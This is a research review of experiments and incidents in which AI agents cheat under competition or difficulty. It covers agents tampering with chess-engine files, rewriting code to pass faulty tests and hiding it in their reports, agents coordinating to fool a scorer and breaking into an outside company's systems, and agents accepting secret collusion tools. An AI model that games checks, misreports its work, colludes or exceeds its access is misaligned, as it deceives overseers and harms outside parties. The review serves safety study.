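The second incident was far more serious. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a particular program using a particular flaw, and under the instructions, any other method counted as failure. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the outcome for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of their joint effort went into fooling the scorer.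 About 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Each agent had its own task and was graded separately, so one agent's pass did not hurt the others' results. Many acted against their own interest. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs but might help the rest cheat. An agent in a rank-order tournament would have no reason to do this. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and were inclined to help their peers. There were some conflicts and cases of impersonation, but these were a small part of what happened.

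About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain their eagerness. Wijk and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. This casts more doubt on the account of motives than on the number of messages.

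The third incident occurred at AISI later the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents acted against real people and organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. A faulty prompt had led some agents to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules, but others that had everything they needed to solve it behaved the same way. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. The ten runs were therefore not independent, and the 21% is a rough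 figure.

Agents can commit serious violations without a rival, but these incidents can't show how often they do, because the public hears of only some cases. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, and outside researchers then found traces of similar activity on twelve more websites. The agents in these incidents might also have behaved worse if they had had a rival.

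An agent's conduct depends on what other agents tell it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board during the Hugging Face attack joined in. OpenAI has since built a test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behavior, so the rates are better evidence of the difference between the models than of what happens in normal use. Will Anderson concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe in groups.

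In a study of competition, "no rival" can therefore mean either that an agent works alone or that it works alongside others it gains nothing by beating. Adding a rival to a solo task often also adds another agent to copy or talk to, so an exploit could spread even if the rivalry had no effect. A fair test would compare rivals with peers that have the same channels of communication, and include agents working alone as a third condition. Competition might even reduce cheating in such a test, since an agent trying to win has a reason to keep an exploit to itself. Agents in the DeepMind experiment could not keep an exploit in an accepted proof to themselves, because the library published every accepted proof.

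## One agent against a game engine

The best-known cases of agents cheating an opponent come from chess matches against an engine, a program that calculates moves. The engine gains nothing by winning and cannot cheat back, so these matches are the smallest step from solo work toward competition. Agents in these matches cheat more when they have reason to expect a loss. But researchers have found a similar pattern in tasks with no opponent, so it is hard to tell what effect the opponent has.

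### Palisade Research's chess experiment

In early 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, which none of them could do by honest play. Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that the models played Black and entered their moves through a command line. The command line also let them read and change the files that ran the game.

Some agents cheated by running Stockfish themselves to find their next move, which was out of bounds. Others tampered with the environment by replacing the engine, overwriting the game's scripts or editing the file that recorded where the pieces stood. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, Stockfish would resign when it rated its own position 500 centipawns behind, about the value of a rook. An agent could therefore win by writing a winning position into the file and waiting for Stockfish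 to resign.

TIME published the first results in February 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's newer o1, did not try to cheat without prompting. About five in six of o1-preview's attempts failed, so counting only successful cheating would have missed most of them.

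These percentages describe the models as they were between January 10 and February 13, when Palisade ran hundreds of games with each. That many games keeps the error from chance fairly small, but a developer can change a model during such a period without telling anyone. In preliminary tests, o1-preview had cheated more often, but Palisade left those tests out because the rate later fell. OpenAI may have caused the drop by tightening the model's safeguards. Palisade's research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, also thinks the study underestimates R1, because heavy demand for that model left it less time to think.

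The description of the opponent strongly affected how often the models cheated, even though the opponent was the same program throughout. Cheating rose when the prompt called Stockfish "powerful". When the prompt called it "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion", GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time. The new wording changed what the models expected of Stockfish, and perhaps also what they thought the researchers wanted.

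Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found almost no such effect in games between equally matched players. They told five models that the opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge, though it was another copy of the same model. For most models, the description shifted the cheating rate by less than one standard error. Their samples were small and their prompts milder than Palisade's, so the two results may not conflict. Describing the opponent as stronger may affect cheating only when it convinces the agent that honest play is hopeless.

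### The price of a hint

An agent in Palisade's experiment could only cheat or lose. In *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking in Closed Frontier Models*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues added a third choice, buying a hint. They tested GPT-5, o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at chess and at a larger form of tic-tac-toe, in which a player needs four in a row on a six-by-six board.

Palisade's harness had led the agent through a fixed cycle of observing, planning, choosing a step and acting. Kroiz and colleagues instead gave it a command line. They also hid the engine's code so that an agent would not recognize Stockfish and give up because of its reputation.

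In the tic-tac-toe version, the agent first reads the program that runs the game. This gives every model a similar chance to notice the ways to cheat, so that differences between models don't merely reflect how much each one explored. The agent then plays an unscored practice game against a strong engine and loses. In the official game that follows, its task is to "set the record" with the highest score it can get. A win earns 10 points, and a draw or a loss loses 1. On any turn the agent can ask for a hint, which gives an optimal move but deducts points. The researchers vary the size of this deduction.

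| Outcome | Score if a hint costs 7 | Score if a hint costs 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Win by cheating, with no penalty | 10 | 10 |
| Win with one hint | 3 | −1 |
| Win with two hints | −4 | −12 |
| Lose without a hint | −1 | −1 |
| Lose after one hint | −8 | −12 |

At a price of 7, winning with one hint beats losing, but a second hint makes even a win worse than a loss. At 11, a win with one hint scores the same as losing without one. Suppose an agent is certain to lose without help and would win with probability $q$ after one hint at price $c$. The hint raises its expected score only if

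$$10q - (1-q) - c > -1, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q > \frac{c}{11}$$

At a price of 7, the hint is worth buying only if it gives the agent at least a 64% chance of winning. At 11, it is not worth buying even if it guarantees a win.

An agent that cared only about points and expected no penalty would never buy a hint, because it could get the same win by cheating without spending points. Buying one therefore suggests some reluctance to cheat. If a hint guarantees the win, cheating saves exactly the hint's price, so an agent that treats cheating as equivalent to losing $F$ points should cheat once the price exceeds $F$. $F$ is the fixed cost in the economic model of a single decisive act of cheating, and an experimenter can try to measure it here.

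Kroiz and colleagues summarize the choice with the hint-hack ratio:

$$\text{hint-hack ratio} = \frac{\text{runs with a hint}}{\text{runs with a hint} + \text{runs with a hack}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the agent bought hints and never cheated, and 0 means that it cheated and never bought hints. The researchers stopped a run as soon as the agent asked for a hint. If an agent attempted both, only its first attempt counted. The ratio excludes runs with neither.

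In both games, the ratio fell roughly in a straight line as the price of hints rose. At a price of 11, all three models almost never bought one. At any given price, Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to cheat and GPT-5 the least. Kroiz and colleagues conclude that these models weigh costs and benefits, cheating more as the honest option becomes more expensive. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, often bought hints even at 11, so they were not responding sensibly to the score.

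The ratio alone cannot show that cheating increased, because it also falls when an agent buys fewer hints. For example, an agent might buy a hint in 12 of 20 runs at a low price, cheat in 4 and do neither in 4, giving a ratio of 12/16, or 0.75. If it stops buying hints at a price of 11 but still cheats in 4 runs, the ratio falls to zero. The ratio is also imprecise, because Kroiz and colleagues ran each price 20 times. With 20 runs, a true ratio anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73 could easily produce an observed 0.5, and the range widens when runs with neither are excluded. The steady trend across prices, models and games is better evidence than any single ratio.

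Hints, the honest alternative, were also less useful than they looked. Kroiz and colleagues note that whoever moves first in this form of tic-tac-toe can always win, and the records of GPT-5's reasoning show the engine moving first. If the engine plays as perfectly as they describe, the agents could not have won the official game with any number of hints. They could not discover this, because each run ended at the first hint. The results therefore show what agents do when they are offered what seems to be an honest way to win, although in one summary of its reasoning, GPT-5 doubted that the hints were one.

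### How failure affects cheating

Kroiz and colleagues varied the result of a practice game to test whether agents cheat because a game seems hard. Some agents practiced against an engine that played worse than random and won, while others practiced against a strong engine and lost. All of them then played the official game against the strong engine. Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more often after losing the practice game. They also bought more hints, which fits the idea that losing led them to look for any kind of help.

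Telling the agents that they had lost a practice game had less effect than having them play and lose one. When the prompt only reported the result, o3 behaved much the same whichever result it read. GPT-5 still cheated more after reading that it had lost, but the difference was smaller than after a real game. Much research on competition introduces a rival in a sentence or two, so it could miss an effect that appears only after an agent has spent some time losing to an opponent.

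Failure can also raise cheating when there is no opponent. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 short programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions, a design taken from *ImpossibleBench*. Two Claude models never cheated. Among the other three, repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it at 67%. Ozer and Nti chose this comparison after seeing the data. Their preregistered test combined both kinds of pressure, and its result was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The finding about failure is therefore promising but needs repeating.

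Roth and colleagues made solo games harder in small steps. They cut Wordle guesses from six to two, added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and shuffled a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. Agents could cheat by reading a hidden solution file or by exploiting a planted bug. For most models and games, cheating rose with each increase in difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, but a similar pattern appeared across five models and three games. Threats of punishment or replacement had little effect on cheating, though two of the models cheated less when threatened.

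In another of their experiments, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, remembering the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but once an agent had cheated, it almost always cheated again. A long match therefore gives an agent more time to find a way to cheat, and then more games in which to repeat it.

An agent's early actions can affect whether it later cheats, even when those actions fail. Kroiz and colleagues reran o3 from just before a given action and from just after it, 20 times each, and compared the hint-hack ratios. In the four runs they examined this way, the turning point was whether o3 tried to read the engine's code or went straight to the practice game. Trying to read the code returned only an error, so o3 learned nothing about the engine, but it was more likely to cheat afterwards. In one run, moving on to the practice game raised the ratio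 from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

A difference of that size between two sets of 20 could be due to chance, especially when researchers pick the largest of several differences, but it recurred across four runs, which makes chance less likely. The reasoning that accompanied the action could also be the cause. Before trying to read the code, o3 had written that it would prefer to avoid hints in order to maximize its score. GPT-5 showed no such pattern, and the project took only two weeks, so this is more a lead for further work than a settled result.

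### Whether "win" permits cheating

Critics can object that these agents did what they were told. Palisade told an agent to win, gave it access to the game's files and matched it against an opponent it could not beat. An agent might reasonably conclude that it was being tested on its computer skills, since many hacking exercises use the same tools. In one losing game, o1-preview reasoned that its task was to beat a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". In the tic-tac-toe study, GPT-5 once reasoned that the researchers seemed to have "set up the game to be hackable". If the objection is right, the agents in such cases misunderstood the rules, and their behavior is weak evidence that they are willing to break them.

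Two results from 2026 support this. In September, Dean Valentine posted a chess test on the forum LessWrong in which he asked current models to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked models to show their chess ability. A request to beat algorithms leaves open whether the agent may use one, whereas a test of ability suggests that it should choose its own moves.

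Ozer and Nti originally told agents to follow the written specification, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added a short passage to the prompt on what to do if the specification and the tests conflicted, seven models completed 280 runs without cheating. Five of those models had cheated in 88% of the matching original runs.

Clearer rules shouldn't get all the credit for this, because the added passage did more than clarify them. It gave the specification priority, forbade the form of cheating that most agents used, and told the agent that reporting the conflict was acceptable. That assurance gave the agent an honest way to finish, which an agent playing Stockfish lacks. A researcher would have to add the parts one at a time to find out which mattered.

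Ambiguity also does not explain why agents hid what they had done. In Ozer and Nti's original runs, 97% of the cheating agents recognized the conflict in their reasoning, and about a third called their own approach a hack or cheating, but only 30% explained the conflict clearly in their report to the user. Kimi K3 explained it clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, so it may well have thought its choice was defensible. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never explained the conflict.

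GPT-5's reasoning in tic-tac-toe was more mixed. Kroiz and colleagues restarted it 200 times from a point just after it had lost the practice game, and it cheated in 43 runs (about 22%). In several, it reasoned beforehand that tampering felt like cheating but that the instructions did not forbid it. Agents that raised this concern cheated about as often as other agents that had considered an exploit, though the sample could not rule out a moderate difference. GPT-5 apparently understood that the researchers might disapprove, which weakens the claim of misunderstanding, but it was right that no one had prohibited tampering.

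Clear rules don't always work either. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as overlaps in the data that inflate a model's score. A prompt that stated what made a solution valid reduced cheating by only about 6 percentage points, from above 50%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate was 8 points higher with the rule than without it. In the solo games of Roth and colleagues, forbidding hacks lowered every model's cheating rate, but never to zero.

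Zhang (2026) reported a seemingly opposite result in *The Troy Moment*, but counted only edits to the tests. Zhang gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven impossible repair tasks and explicitly forbade them to edit the tests. Agents edited the tests in 3 of the 52 runs in which a forged message claimed to authorize it, and in none of the other 150, even though about two-thirds of those prompts mentioned that a peer had done so. As in *ImpossibleBench*, the ban left other ways to cheat open. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol never edited a test either, yet it cheated in 86% of runs by rewriting its own code to satisfy the faulty test.

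The objection therefore holds for part of the evidence. Loose wording probably explains much of the cheating in Palisade's experiment, but finding out how much would require rerunning it under explicit rules. Loose wording is a weaker explanation for agents that recognize a conflict with their instructions and then conceal how they resolved it.

### Separating the opponent from the difficulty

An agent may cheat against Stockfish because it wants to defeat an opponent or because it cannot otherwise complete its task. Neither Palisade nor Kroiz and colleagues can distinguish between these reasons. Every agent in Palisade's experiment faced an engine it could not beat. Kroiz and colleagues varied what the agent had to give up for help and the result of the practice game, but the official game always had an opponent, so they have no solo baseline.

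In the board games of *CheatBench*, a newer test, the agent starts from a favorable position, so an honest win at least looks possible. The agent counts as cheating if it calls a chess or Go engine whose address it finds in the opponent's settings. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this and Claude Fable 5.1 did it in 2% of games, compared with 25% for GPT-6 Astra, 82% for GPT-6 Sol, 93% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 100% for Grok 4.7. Some current models therefore cheat even when they start with an advantage, though these rates don't show whether they could have won honestly from those positions against that opponent. The harness also affects the rate. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 25% to 57.5% when Phan and colleagues moved it to a general-purpose harness.

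The table shows the range of cheating rates across models for each combination of opponent and difficulty.

| | Honest success looks possible | Honest success is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 0% to 100% (Phan and colleagues, board games) | 0% to 37% (Palisade, chess against Stockfish) |
| No opponent | 0% to 56% (Roth and colleagues, games with a hidden solution) | 0% to 100% (Ozer and Nti, contradictory tests) |

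Subtracting one row from the other would not measure the effect of an opponent, because the models in Palisade's experiment are much older than the others and the opportunities to cheat differ in every cell. These opportunities can differ even within one collection of games. In Roth and colleagues' solo games, agents could read the answer, which happened in 13% of runs on average, or exploit a bug, which happened in 35%. In the two-player games, an agent could instead read its opponent's private instructions, which happened in 18% of runs, or insert text into what the opponent read, which happened in 4%. In one bargaining game, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned to insert text to make its opponent accept an offer of nothing. These rates cannot show whether rivals make cheating more or less common, because a solo player has no opponent whose instructions it could read or change.

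A better experiment could reuse most of the tic-tac-toe set-up. Kroiz and colleagues used a weak engine only for practice, but agents could also play it in the official game, which would give them a match they could win. For the solo version, a researcher could keep the same board, files, points and hints, but block some squares and ask the agent to complete four in a row within a set number of moves. Some of these puzzles would be solvable and others impossible. Agents in every version would need a practice round with the same result, since losing one changes how they behave later. If agents cheated as often on the impossible puzzles as against the unbeatable engine, the opponent would have mattered only because it was too strong to beat.

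## Experiments that vary competitive pressure or offer an unfair tool

No well-known experiment counts how often agents tamper with the environment when given the same task with and without a rival, or with and without a ranking, while everything else stays the same. The effect of competition on tampering therefore appears to be unmeasured, though such a study may exist among the many new papers on AI agents.

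Several experiments come close to testing whether competition leads AI agents to use rule-breaking tools. Some change the wording or stakes of a contest, and one offers a competitor a secret advantage. Most measure what agents write, so they are better evidence about lying and boasting than about tool use.

The two-player games of Roth and colleagues come closest to measuring tampering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read its opponent's instructions or inserted text into what its opponent read. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro inserted text in 31% of runs, and no other model did so in more than 6%.

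The solo games offered different ways to cheat from the games against an opponent, so differences between the two don't show an effect of rivalry. Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in only 7% to 8% of solo runs, which makes it look worse against an opponent. Grok 4.1 Fast shows the opposite pattern. It read a hidden solution in 56% of solo runs, but against an opponent it read the other player's instructions in 26% of runs and never inserted text.

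### One sentence that looked like a group effect

A single sentence can make a comparison between solo and group work misleading, as Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, as in *ImpossibleBench*, and forbade them to write code just to pass that test.

When GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, before the record held any submissions to copy, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

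Agents cheated 26 percentage points more often in teams than alone, but the whole difference came from a sentence that only the team instructions included, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid added that sentence to the solo instructions, 30 of 68 agents cheated (44%), and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did (6%).

Vaid's agents were teammates, so these results do not measure rivalry. They are relevant because a contest nearly always comes with a statement of how entries win, which solo tasks often lack.

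Contests also tend to show competitors one another's results, and seeing those results had an even larger effect on cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly reduced this effect. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated.

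Seeing six teammates fail honestly raised agents' cheating rate from 0% to 14%, even though the agents had no example of cheating to copy. A leaderboard full of failed entries might have the same effect on an agent that isn't trying to beat anyone.

Warnings reduced cheating. When the record showed that one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated, but only 12 of 80 did so after an honest teammate posted a warning. It is unclear whether rivals would post such warnings. An honest competitor would gain by exposing a cheat, but might not want to draw attention to a trick that others could use.

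The effect also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Debates in which the loser is removed

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary debates between AI models with debates that only one model could win. In both versions, the models worked on the same question over several rounds and read one another's proposals. The competitive prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game in which the loser would receive nothing and be "removed from the platform". The main group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.

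Another model rated the proposals for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about their own quality, and attacks on opponents. Ma and colleagues combined these ratings into an "over-competition" score, which rose on all three kinds of task. They also tried adding a judge that commented on the quality of each proposal after every round.

| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
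|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The answers also got worse. Accuracy on the factual questions fell from 24% to 20%, and the factual reliability of the persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose least on questions with a correct answer, perhaps because boasting is less useful when someone can check the result. The judge reduced the boasting but also lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 20% to 10%.

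This experiment has a control condition, which most work on competing agents lacks. But the other models were present in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of high stakes on a group, not the effect of adding a rival to an agent that worked alone. The prompt also introduced the prize and the threat of removal together, so their effects can't be separated. In the solo games of Roth and colleagues, threats of replacement hardly affected cheating, but that may not hold for boasting.

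A group of ten models boasted less than the group of four on every task, with scores of 0.92 against 1.18 on the essays, for example. But the larger group included six other models, so its members may simply have been less prone to boasting.

The debaters broke no rule by doing this, because they were allowed to write whatever they liked, and inflammatory language is a common way to argue for a position.

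### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client chooses between them using only their public statements. An auditing model that can read the profiles then counts the false claims. The experiment covered 50 contracts and six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

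Even when the instructions did not mention deception, the agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of contests in which each bidder submitted a single proposal. Explicit permission to deceive raised this range only slightly, to 90%–98%. In longer negotiations, permission increased the average number of false claims per contest from about 3.2 to 4.2.

Ying and colleagues then let agents review the transcript of a contest, including the opponent's moves, and rewrite their own instructions once before bidding again. Some agents had guidance to favor honesty or deception. Those without guidance drifted toward deception. When allowed to deceive, Qwen3-Max won 12% of contests before the revision and 56% after it, and it made false claims more often after the revision.

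Every contest in this design has a rival bidder, so the experiment can't show that competition teaches agents to lie. An agent whose abilities fall short of the client's needs has a reason to lie even when it is the only bidder. Ying and colleagues could test the effect of competition by having the same agents pitch for the same contracts without rivals.

Difficulty may also matter here. No model won more than 12% of the single-proposal contests before revising its instructions, which suggests that honest bids from these agents had little chance of winning. Ying and colleagues maintain that honest strategies remained viable. Even if they are right, an agent that had just lost might not have known that. Agents in chess and tic-tac-toe cheated more after a loss.

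The high starting rate is another problem, because adding a rival can hardly make lying more common if agents already lie in about nine contests out of ten. A study of competition would need contracts that agents usually describe honestly when they bid alone.

### Training for an audience

Competition can also affect a model during training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The simulated audience compared competing messages, and the training made the models more likely to write the kind it preferred. The control was each model before this training.

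The models became more dishonest as they became more successful, even though their prompts told them to stay truthful. A 6.3% gain in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with a 188.6% rise in disinformation.

I think the audience caused this more than the rival did. If the audience had rated each message on its own, the training would still have favored whatever pleased it, including exaggeration. El and Zou's results are good evidence that training on approval can make a model less honest, and competing companies may well train their models this way. Comparing training on pairwise choices with training on separate ratings would show whether competition itself adds to the effect.

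Market selection may also produce results that resemble cheating on a score, without any dishonest intent. In one condition of *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents gradually used less text and became less accurate, although no one had told them how payment worked or given them feedback.

Two other studies examine how agents respond to their standing relative to others. *NeuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy, found that GPT-5 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to pull a peer down to equalize outcomes, while Mistral Small 3.2 focused on its own gains. The models did this through choices the experiment offered them, like the students who paid to lower a classmate's score.

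In the other, *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents earn "karma" by choosing posts, some of them harmful. Ten agents that could see one another's karma competed in a tournament. The agents that chose the fewest harmful posts ranked highest, and nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices. Gemma 3 27B chose harmful posts 91.7% of the time and came last. Economic theory explains misconduct by the contestant's gain, but most of these agents lost karma by it. They may have misjudged what would win, or they may not have been weighing the payoff.

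Penalties didn't seem to reduce harmful posting either. Agents chose harmful posts 63.3% of the time after the site removed one of their posts and 34.5% of the time after a round with no removal. Agents that often choose harmful posts also have more of them removed, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that penalties increase harmful posting.

### Secret tools offered to one player

The experiments on debates, bids and audiences don't give agents a forbidden tool. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered competing agents a tool that would help them at the other players' expense. They tested twelve models, eight of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

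Partway through a series of games, one player receives an offer of a secret tool. The offer states that "This tool is unfair to other players" and asks the player to accept or refuse. A player that accepts must name a partner, who receives an invitation and decides separately. The tool works only if both agree, and the remaining players never learn about it. One version of the tool is a private message channel, and the other gives the pair strategic hints.

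Zeng and Rudzicz used two games. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and claim they match the card named for that round. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. In *Cleanup*, players earn points by collecting apples, which stop growing if the nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps everyone but earns no points directly. Players can also "zap" one another, freezing the victim for five steps.

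Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused every offer. The four smallest models each accepted all 500 offers of each tool, but repeating a prompt reveals much less than changing it. As Zeng and Rudzicz note, a model given the same prompt repeatedly nearly always makes the same decision, so 500 repetitions reveal little more than 50 would.

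The consent step stopped many alliances. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints, but only 3% of its acceptances led to a working alliance, because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time and Claude refused. The invitation to share hints was also much more forceful than the original offer. It promised an "unbeatable advantage" and described the alliance as a way of "ensuring your source code survives", so the models that accepted it faced a threat to their survival as well as rivalry.

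### How wording changes the decision

The game's instructions told players to maximize their chance of survival and their points. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed that instruction, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hints fell from 100% to 14%. It still faced opponents, so most of its willingness to accept came from the stated goal. Like the agents that cheated more as honest hints became more expensive, it responded to what it stood to gain.

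The same change had no effect on the eight open-weight models. Seven kept accepting, and Qwen2.5-72B kept refusing. The seven may accept almost anything a prompt offers, in which case neither the goal nor the rivals explain their behavior.

The tool's description affected even the two models that had refused it. The table shows how often they accepted the tool when Zeng and Rudzicz reworded the offer without changing what the tool did.

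| Description of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5, channel | Claude Sonnet 4.5, hints | Qwen2.5-72B, channel | Qwen2.5-72B, hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided by the game designer, called unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Found among other tools, called unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Found among other tools, not called unfair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Neutral, with no mention of fighting or eliminating players | 100% | 49% | 58% | 90% |
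| Called unfair, with a list of ethical concerns | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that these models react to warning words in the offer more than to the harm the tool would do. A real attacker would have no reason to include such words, so refusing an offer labeled unfair is weak evidence that a model would refuse the same tool in practice. The ethical list also led the other large models to refuse almost every offer. Most of the small models kept accepting, though a version of the list that added penalties lowered Mistral 7B's acceptance rate to 42%.

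Over ten offers, each with a stronger ethical argument against the tool, GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 40%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received increasingly strong arguments for accepting the tool but never accepted it.

In a control experiment with neutral wording, Zeng and Rudzicz offered tools that were available to every player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never accepted an analysis tool and accepted a guidance tool only 37% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B refused both every time. Zeng and Rudzicz reasonably take this as proof that the models were not simply agreeing to whatever they were offered. But it also means that when a model such as Claude refuses an unfair tool, the refusal may reflect reluctance to use any extra tool rather than a sense of fairness. The two models may even have preferred the secret tools because only those offered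 an advantage over the other players.

Newer models turn down the openly unfair offer more often, though not consistently. Zeng and Rudzicz made 50 offers of each kind to four newer models in *Liar's Bar*.

| Model | Unfair channel | Unfair hints | Neutral channel | Neutral hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
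| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel and never the unfair hints, while GPT-5.6 Sol strongly preferred the hints. A general willingness to cheat rivals would not produce such opposite patterns.

When the prompt added that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of the unfair hints fell from 68% to 36%, and Claude Opus 5's acceptance of the unfair channel fell from 100% to 20%. Opus 5 accepted every time under one of five versions of the wording and never under the other four, although the versions differed only in the players' names and the phrasing of the sentence about the evaluator. Because such small edits can have effects this large, researchers who add a rival in only one version of a prompt cannot attribute the result to the rival.

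### A competitive game and a mixed one

Agents accepted offers at almost identical rates in *Liar's Bar* and *Cleanup*, although *Liar's Bar* is more competitive. Only one player survives to the end of *Liar's Bar*, while everyone in *Cleanup* benefits from a clean river. In both games, ten models accepted nearly every offer and the same two refused. This doesn't rule out an effect of competition, because rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference between the games. The *Cleanup* instructions also recommended zapping for "competitive advantage", so both games encouraged rivalry.

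The consequences differed more than the acceptance rates. Zeng and Rudzicz studied them in games between four small models. In *Liar's Bar*, the rate at which the pair with the private channel challenged each other's bluffs fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. The other two players' scores stayed at about 3 points. The pair could gain without taking points from anyone because the rules also reward players for leaving honest claims unchallenged and for getting rid of their cards.

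In *Cleanup*, the opposite happened. The pair with the channel gained nothing, while the other two players' average score collapsed from 5.5 to 0.3.

The software probably contributed more to that collapse than the agents' teamwork did. According to one version of the paper, accepting the tool guaranteed that the pair's zaps would hit the other players. When Zeng and Rudzicz turned off this guarantee for 20 games, the victims' average score fell only from 5.8 to 5.3. The agents zapped as often as before but seldom did much damage. A version that adds the newer models repeats the original scores but describes the rules as the same with and without the tool. The *Cleanup* scores are therefore poor evidence of how much harm agents can do by colluding.

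The prompts may also have partly led to the agents' agreements in *Liar's Bar*. About 74% of the agents' private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner. Zeng and Rudzicz state that the agents were not prompted to do this, but the invitation to share hints includes the condition that an agent never challenge its partner, and the invitation to the channel follows the same template.

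### Whether accepting the tool breaks a rule

In the original offer, the game designer, who also sets the rules, provides the tool. The rules of *Liar's Bar* don't forbid private messages, so a player could reasonably treat the tool as a special power that is part of the game. In that case, accepting it breaks no rule, even if the result is unfair.

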